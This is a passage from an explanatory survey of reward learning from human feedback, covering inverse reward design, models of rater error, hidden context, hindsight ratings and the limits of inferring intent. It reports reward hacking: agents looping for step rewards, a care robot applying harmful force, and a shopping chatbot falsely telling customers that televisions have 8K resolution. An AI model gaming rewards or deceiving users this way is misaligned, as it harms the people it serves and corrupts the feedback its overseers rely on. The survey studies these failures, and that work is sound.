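The method still depends on someone choosing informative environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the robot choose them. After the designer writes a proxy, the robot looks for the environment where a new proxy would give it the most information about the true reward, and asks the designer to write one for that environment. In a simplified driving task with 14 robotics experts, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. It also exposed failures that the researchers' list of violations would have missed, such as a car narrowly avoiding a crash. But the robot can only choose from environments it can simulate, so someone still has to make sure that something like lava is among them. In the earlier *Active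 Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the training environment is fixed and the robot asks the designer to compare reward functions.

Sources of evidence can also contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant booking a flight for someone who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The flights cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. A reward based on her words strongly favours the $9 flight, and one based on her past choices strongly favours the $1 flight. Multiplying the likelihoods works badly here, because each source makes the other's reward extremely unlikely, and the rescaled result may be meaningless. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead looks for rewards that would produce behaviour in between. The assistant would then consider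 all four flights and could ask her before booking. This protects against one source being wrong but gives less guidance when both are right.

### Rewards as a form of communication

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. If someone says "some of the apples are red", we usually infer that not all of them are, although the sentence would be true if they were. The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this in 1975 by assuming that speakers are cooperative, so someone who meant that all the apples were red would have said so.

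Later researchers have modelled this with Bayes' rule. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from those words. In inverse reward design, the speaker is the designer, the literal listener is an agent that maximises the proxy as written, and the pragmatic listener is the robot that infers the true reward. Z(w) accounts for the other proxies the designer could have written. In the grass example, Alice would probably have written a different reward if she didn't dislike grass, so the robot inferred that she does.

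Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, extended the method to language. In their simulations, an expert teaches a learner to pick mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or describe the value of a feature, such as being green. An expert who cares only about the current patch of mushrooms often gives instructions, or exaggerates how good a feature is if that leads to the right choice there. An expert who also considers future patches gives accurate descriptions.

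A listener that knows how far ahead the expert is thinking can learn more from the same words than a literal listener. But if it wrongly assumes that the expert is thinking far ahead, it reads too much into a remark about one patch and does worse than a literal listener. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the listener infer both how far ahead the expert was thinking and what the expert valued. A robot could be misled in the same way if it was wrong about which environments Alice had tested. If it wrongly thought she had seen lava, it would take her silence about lava as permission to enter it.

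### Language models

As of December 2026, no known work had applied the full 2017 method to a language model. Researchers have instead used language models to do the reward designer's job. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), users described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples, and GPT-3's judgement of the agent's behaviour served as the reward. Newer systems write the reward as code, train an agent on it, examine the result and revise the code. This is called iterative reward design, sometimes also abbreviated IRD, but it solves the forward problem. *RDA* (2026), for example, defines the task as finding the reward that produces the policy with the highest score for following an instruction.

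Rewards written by language models fail in familiar ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes one that gave an agent 0.02 for every step forward in a task that involved unlocking a door. The agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and completed the task about 5% of the time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several systems that use language models to write rewards for simulated robots. Nine of the 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. In a care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

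The idea behind inverse reward design also applies to prompts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a proxy that leaves out requirements the user never stated and alternatives they had already rejected. One could ask which intentions would have led the user to write that prompt, given the cases they were thinking of. But the calculation is hard to apply to language models. The first approximation requires knowing how the system would behave under each of many alternative rewards, which could mean a separate training run for each. The second requires only one training run, but it still has to compare the trained model's responses with everything else the model might have written. Both also require a list of features, and nobody has one for the qualities of a good answer.

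Language models have general knowledge about what people want, which the Lavaland robot lacked. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models text versions of small grid tasks without explaining the aim. In one task, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a circular track but earns reward for stepping on arrows. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth over a single arrow, while a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, an open model, went round the track as intended.

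The same kind of knowledge could supply a better prior. Training without lava doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, so if it starts out 99% sure that lava is harmful, it will expect the direct path to be worth −12.9 and take the detour. It doesn't have to assume the worst about everything new, so it could still take a longer route to reach a pot of gold. Its safety would depend on what the language model has learned about people in general, because Alice's reward still contains no information about lava. Further training on a proxy might also undo the benefit. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models directly on the visible rewards in their tasks, those rewards rose, but performance on the intended aims did not improve and sometimes got worse.

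## Models of how other kinds of feedback are produced

Few people write reward functions, but most people signal what they want in other ways, such as comparing clips of behaviour, pushing a robot's arm aside, pressing a thumbs-down button or switching a machine off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents one formula for interpreting all of these signals, and inverse reward design is a special case of it.

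### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice, even if nobody laid out the alternatives. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who demonstrates a route could have shown a different one. To interpret the choice, a system needs the set of options the person had. It also needs a grounding function, ψ (psi), which matches each option with something the robot might do, because a reward function scores behaviour and cannot score a shove or a sentence. If c is the option the person chose and r is a candidate for the true reward, the Boltzmann model gives

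P(c | r) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))])

Here E[r(ψ(c))] is the expected reward of the behaviour matched with option c, and the sum runs over every option c′. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over rewards, as in inverse reward design.

| Feedback | Options | Matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
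| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stay still, or carry on as planned |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

For a comparison of two clips, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The choice gives information only about features that differ between the clips, so if the robots in both clips reach the goal, the robot being trained learns nothing about how much the goal matters.

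A correction needs more interpretation. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm ten centimetres to the left halfway along its path. The grounding spreads this change smoothly along the path, so the arm keeps its original endpoints but curves left in between. The robot then looks for rewards that make this curve better than the curves other pushes would have produced.

Switching a robot off can be strong evidence of what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to deliver a parcel. The delivery is worth 2 to the owner, the harm to her from crossing the rug is either 0 or 4, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she switches the robot off 12% of the time if the rug doesn't matter and 88% of the time if it does. If the robot began with even odds and is switched off, it should assign an 88% probability to her minding about the rug. If she is watching and lets it carry on, that probability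 should fall to 12%.

For a written reward, the formula gives the same likelihood as inverse reward design. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, E[r(ψ(c))] corresponds to w·φ(proxy) in that method, and the denominator corresponds to Z(w). Alice's reward was uninformative about lava because none of her options led to behaviour that differed with respect to lava. A comparison can be uninformative about the goal for the same reason.

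The formula also changes the meaning of some familiar signals. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore match a punishment with the behaviour the person expected, so a thumbs-down means that an answer was worse than the person expected, though it may still be fairly good. The state of a room can also be feedback. If a carpet on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot can infer that it should do the same.

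When people can give several kinds of feedback, their choice of kind, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is also evidence. Suppose the owner could also have steered the robot around the rug. If only the rug bothered her, a delivery by that route would still be worth 2, so she would usually steer the robot and would switch it off only about 12% of the time. If she didn't want the parcel delivered at all, any delivery would be worth −2, and she would switch the robot off about 79% of the time. A robot that considers only "off" and "carry on" would miss this evidence.

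Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. The options the person chose from are a particular risk, because the robot usually has to guess them.

### Trying six kinds of feedback

If feedback signals are independent given the true reward, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. In the small environments Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for working out the details.

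Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a larger test with six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. Each description was a score for a type of situation and action rather than for a particular clip. They trained agents on the rewards learned from this feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

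Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF. However, the feedback came from software that knew the true reward. The software produced descriptions by grouping similar situations and actions and reporting each group's average true reward, which is close to giving the learner the true reward itself. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

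Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the six kinds of feedback and averaged the scores. This matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average kind in a walking task. Jeon and colleagues propose multiplying the probabilities instead, so the result is weak evidence about their method.

They also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent would do. In one environment, agents performed almost as well as experts with rewards that correlated weakly with the true one, while in another, agents were mediocre despite a high correlation. A developer therefore can't choose between kinds of feedback just by checking which reward model best predicts the true reward.

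### A separate β for each comparison

The formula describes a person's mistakes with a single number, β. But real mistakes have patterns, as the last few sections showed, and several groups have tried to model particular patterns.

Horter and colleagues, whose method lowers β for choices that a language model suspects of bias, give the Linda problem as an example. After reading that Linda was a student activist, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If D is the language model's estimate of the probability that a choice reflects such a bias, then

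β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets where β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters pick the biased answer and one picks the sound answer. Each label is in effect a vote weighted by β, so the reward model will score the sound answer higher if the β of that choice is more than three times the β of each biased choice. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a judge that gives D = 0.2 for the sound choice and 0.8 for the biased ones produces weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and the sound vote wins easily. A less certain judge that gives 0.4 and 0.6 produces weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the three biased votes narrowly win.

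This explains why fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 worked no better in their experiment than fixing it at 1, since the majority still determines the result when all labels have equal weight. The variable β gave an accuracy of 67.6% with three biased labels to each sound one, and 53.5% with five. It also raised the accuracy of a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's verdicts were consistently backwards, and reversed them if so. They chose k and θ by how well the resulting weights separated sound choices from biased ones. A developer without known right answers would find both steps harder.

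The method is not strictly a model of how people choose. In the Boltzmann model, β describes a person's reliability before they choose, but here it depends on which answer they picked, so the probabilities of the two possible choices need not add up to one. Horter and colleagues do this for a practical reason: lowering β for every answer to a tricky question would also discount the raters who got it right. But it means that the judge's opinion of the answers, rather than a better account of the raters, reverses the ranking.

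### Disagreement from hidden context

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 units of value per user on average. But if each user picks the response that is better for them, 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the reward model scores leaving it out 1.39 higher than mentioning it.

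Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%. If the minority falsely rank A last, A's average falls to 60% and B comes first. A group of raters who understood this could steer a chatbot without rating their favourite answer any higher.

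Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution of scores, whose width reflects how much the value of an answer varies with the hidden context. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

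The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. With the first version, the answers explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure showed that something was missing from the mixed data.

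They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
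| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution of scores helped only when the researchers used it cautiously, judging each answer by the bottom of its range. A harmful answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its range is wide and the bottom is low. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores.

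This kind of caution treats all disagreement as a warning. If everyone were lukewarm about general college advice but divided over the Pell Grant information, a cautious score would penalize the Pell Grant information for that division, and the students who needed it would lose out again. Detecting hidden context lets a developer see that different people or standards favor different answers, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

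### What the rater believed

Feedback based on a rater's mistaken belief can still be useful if the learner is given that belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A standard learner infers from this approval that hovering in front of the ball is good, but a learner that is also given what the raters thought they saw can infer that grasping is good and stop rewarding the hovering.

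The earlier work by Lang, Foote and colleagues on deceptive inflation made a similar correction, but represented a rater's beliefs as probabilities over everything the agent might have done. Lang and Forré find it more realistic that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". In their model, a rater who sees an observation o gives it the value

Σ (strength of the feature the rater believes is present in o) × (value of the feature to the rater)

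The learner knows the believed strengths and solves for the values. It then applies those values to the features that were really there.

The solution may not be unique. If raters believe in every video that the hand grasped and lifted the ball, their feedback determines only the total value of grasping and lifting, and the learner can't tell what a grasp without a lift is worth. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

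Nobody has a list of a real person's features, so the paper also proves that a substitute list is enough if a linear formula can translate it into the person's own features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. It suggests taking the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test this proposal.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, also learn rewards from beliefs, in this case the learner's own. A chatbot, for example, can't observe a user's goals or mood, so it must estimate them from the conversation. The learner keeps a probability for each hidden state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the expected features under them.

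Their main result separates two sources of error in the learned reward. Error from having few comparisons shrinks as people provide more. Error from a faulty model of how the hidden state changes does not, however many comparisons there are. The proof requires that

(1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1

where κ₁ (kappa) measures how much the possible next states overlap for any two current states, and κ₂ measures the same for observations. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. When the product is 0.6, errors in the estimated beliefs can build up to at most 2.5 times the error added at each step.

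This condition is hard to meet. If a user keeps the same goal throughout a conversation, two users with different goals never end up in the same state, so κ₁ is 0 and the condition fails. The method might still work in such cases, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Rating after the consequences

Developers can also let raters see what happens before they rate, which avoids having to model their mistaken expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out. A chatbot can make that prediction more favourable without improving the result. In their example, a customer wants an 8K television, none of the three on offer has that resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that two of them do.

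Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, then a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't get a better outcome by exaggerating. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't bias the errors in its own favour.

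Liang and colleagues used language models as both customers and raters during training, then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. The researchers also calculated a true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

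| Measure | Immediate-feedback training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. It was also more accurate on general tests of truthfulness, although its extra training covered only shopping.

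Shopping for a product with one stated requirement is a favourable case for hindsight feedback, because the outcome arrives quickly and is easy to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. Hindsight can also be one-sided. People in the study who bought nothing received no new information, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

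### Changing the people instead of the model

All the methods so far try to fit the learner to the person. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether raters can learn to compare clips of behaviour in the way the algorithm assumes. It considers the two accounts of these comparisons that Knox and colleagues had studied, one based on total reward and the other on regret.

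Participants first learned the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried three ways of influencing them:

- **Displaying the numbers.** Participants saw each route's total reward or regret. Their choices moved significantly towards whichever number they saw, but this requires knowing the true reward, so developers could not use it in practice.
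- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. Choices again moved significantly in the intended direction, with ten people per group.
- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by regret. With nine people per group, only the first wording had a statistically significant effect, and it was small.

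The learned reward was usually better when people's choices conformed to the model, but there was an exception. People trained to judge by total reward did so more consistently, yet the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than the control group's. Training carried over to a new game for total reward but not for regret. Participants found regret more tiring to calculate, and untrained people already followed it fairly closely.

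A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. They could check the results against the true reward because they had taught it to the participants. With a real chatbot, a developer who rewords a question cannot easily tell whether people are now reporting the same preferences more clearly or answering a different question. Both questions may be worth asking. As the researchers point out, winning a lottery is better than losing it when judged by total reward, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret, and a system that learned from both kinds of judgement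 would have more information than one that learned from only one.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to giving less weight to some people's choices is that it replaces their judgement with the developer's. This objection applies most directly to Horter and colleagues, whose judge can overrule three raters out of four. They reply that they discount raters' choices only where psychologists have found people to be less rational. They add that although mental shortcuts save people time, that is not a reason to pass them on to a language model, especially as users may then accept its biased answers without much question.

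How good this reply is depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own, as representatives of the wider population, to decide what the system should do.

If raters provide evidence, it is good practice to discount their likely errors. In the Linda problem, for example, it does not wrong the raters to follow the laws of probability instead of their answers. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers can correct them as they would correct themselves. But if raters have authority, giving their choices less weight is more like discarding votes, which a voter's bad reasoning does not usually justify.

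The reply is therefore strong for the questions in the experiment, which the researchers chose because one answer was more rational than the other. It is weaker where a supposed bias might reflect what the person values. Someone who turns down a favourable gamble because of the possible loss may be making a mistake, or may care more about losses than gains, and a judge familiar with the psychological literature could label both as loss aversion.

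The hindsight method avoids much of this difficulty because the people who receive the advice revise their own ratings, so nobody has to declare the first ones irrational. Where that is impractical, Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role raters play in it. A developer could then discount doubtful judgements about whether a medical answer is accurate, while giving equal weight to everyone's view of how blunt it should be.

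## Whether intent can be recovered from feedback

Even with unlimited feedback, a system can infer the wrong reward for two reasons. Several rewards may fit the feedback equally well (non-identifiability), or the system's model of how people give feedback may be wrong (misspecification), in which case the reward that fits best may be far from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will ever fully eliminate either problem when inferring rewards from behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains. In practice, it therefore matters how much harm each problem causes.

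### One behaviour, many explanations

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best. For example, the best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled or raised by ten points. More varied feedback resolves other ambiguity, as when a comparison sets accuracy against caution. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a third kind, which would remain even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, because we don't know how rational the person is.

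They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Only the behaviour is visible. Take the owner who switches the heater on at 66°F and off at 70°F:

| Planner | Reward | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | R: higher near 68°F | A room near 68°F |
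| Anti-rational: takes the worst action | −R: lower near 68°F | Any other temperature, but always gets it wrong |
| Indifferent: works the heater this way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because we can always pick a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example. A poker player holds a full house that only a pair of tens in her opponent's hand could beat, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help us tell which one she has, but only if we assume she acts sensibly on that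 knowledge.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry, since reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. RLHF avoids the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one. No number of comparisons could establish this assumption, obvious as it may seem.

A system that assumed nothing about the planner could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its regret at least half the largest possible.

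### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Many explanations fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together.

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward that explain the behaviour can run the planner to reproduce it. A description of the pair is therefore also a description of the behaviour, give or take a few instructions, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
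2. Absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both gives a third.
3. A pair that matches our own judgements about people has to be longer. It must record how strong each bias is, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

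The third step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. If the conjecture were false, we still couldn't use simplicity to determine whether the owner likes or hates a room at 68°F. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, and the programming language, not the owner, would determine which version is slightly shorter. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, but would first have to know which pair is sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

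### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

One possible assumption is that people are close to rational. This rules out the anti-rational owner, but not someone who wants exactly what they do, mistakes included, since that person would be perfectly rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. We don't conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. To avoid that conclusion, a system also has to limit which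 rewards it considers. Inverse reward design does this by allowing only weighted sums of chosen features.

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. If the poker player's brain ran a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, she would be trying to win the money. But to interpret the program this way, we would have to know which part of it represents her chance of winning, and nobody can yet identify that in a brain.

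A language model might be a more practical source. People often write about what others want and which of their choices were mistakes, and a model trained on this text can predict such judgements. Horter and colleagues relied on this when they had a language model decide which ratings to give a lower β. But what people write is also behaviour, which an anti-rational planner could explain too, so this approach does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The developer rules out that explanation by deciding to trust what people say about one another.

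That assumption is mild, and hardly anyone would dispute it for the heater, but it gives less guidance where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and another in which some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational. Horter and colleagues' method also helped little with biases that their language model could not reliably recognise.

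### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the difficulty matters most when we want an AI system to make better decisions than people do. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer every possible question. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

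A system that followed a perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce what the person does. To do better, it has to discard the person's mistakes and keep everything else, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Models are usually judged by how well they predict behaviour, but predictive accuracy doesn't help decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He thinks a simple error model is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that work in cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined, as critics who deny that intent is a reward function already believe.

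A language model's knowledge can help to correct mistakes that people recognise once someone points them out, such as the student's missed deadline and most arithmetic errors. It can't be relied on to correct mistakes that nobody has recognised, which may be the most serious ones when designing a city.

### Small errors in the feedback model

Even if the normative assumptions are sound, a feedback model that isn't exactly right can produce bad results. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with the graduate student. A system that correctly assumes people underestimate how long tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that instead attributes the student's behavior to a taste for short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

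*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks whether a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts, and represents the reward as a list of numbers, such as feature weights.

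Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that tolerance but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

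In one example, actions range from 0 to 1. People whose reward parameter is near 1 favour high actions, and those whose parameter is near 0 favour low ones. A person with a parameter near 0 might still wildly overvalue a tiny interval around the action 1. The interval is so narrow that this person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. But if the only recorded action falls inside it, the system will infer a parameter near 1.

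Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide with exactly the actions in the record. Each action in the interval is very likely compared with its neighbours, but the interval is so small that the person would seldom choose anything in it.

Their second theorem assumes that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

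average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

With unlimited data, each candidate reward can be scored by the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. The true reward's score falls short of the best that any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred reward has the highest score of any candidate, so it can beat the true reward by at most that amount. Because the graph of the score curves downwards, a reward far from the peak would score much lower, so the true reward must be close to the inferred one.

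If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.28. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves that bound to about 0.14.

However, c can be very small. For a comparison in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, it is p(1 − p), where p is the most one-sided probability that any candidate reward allows. If no candidate makes raters more than 82% likely to agree, 2/c is about 13. If some make them 99% likely to agree, it is about 200. Near-unanimous choices are also a poor guide to how much better one answer is. A 99% rate of agreement implies a difference in reward of 4.6 and a 99.9% rate implies 6.9, so a small error in estimating how often raters make mistakes greatly changes the inferred difference.

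Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone move up supports two separate ranges for that parameter.

The researchers tested the relationship in simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In the grids, the demonstrator either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In both settings, small divergences between the assumed model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from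 near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The system had to infer only one number, and the better models were better because the researchers had mixed the players' own behaviour into them. Guessing at people's biases may not improve a model.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

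Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors in the assumed model of human behavior leave the conclusion intact, however large they are. With unlimited data, a system that assumes the Boltzmann model will learn a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others and sometimes takes each of the rest, in whatever pattern. If the system must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong β. A system that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

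This explains why the Boltzmann model works for careless raters, who still pick the better answer more than half the time, but fails for biased raters, who don't.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that this holds even for arbitrarily small errors. To see why, suppose each state has a value V, and we add 0.9 × V(next state) − V(current state) to the reward for every step. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the amount subtracted on leaving a state cancels the amount added on reaching it. The total changes only by a constant, so the person behaves the same however large V is. With a discount factor of 0.91, the terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves a penalty of 1% of V. If V is 1,000 in some state,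 every visit there carries a penalty of 10 that could not have been inferred from the person's behaviour.

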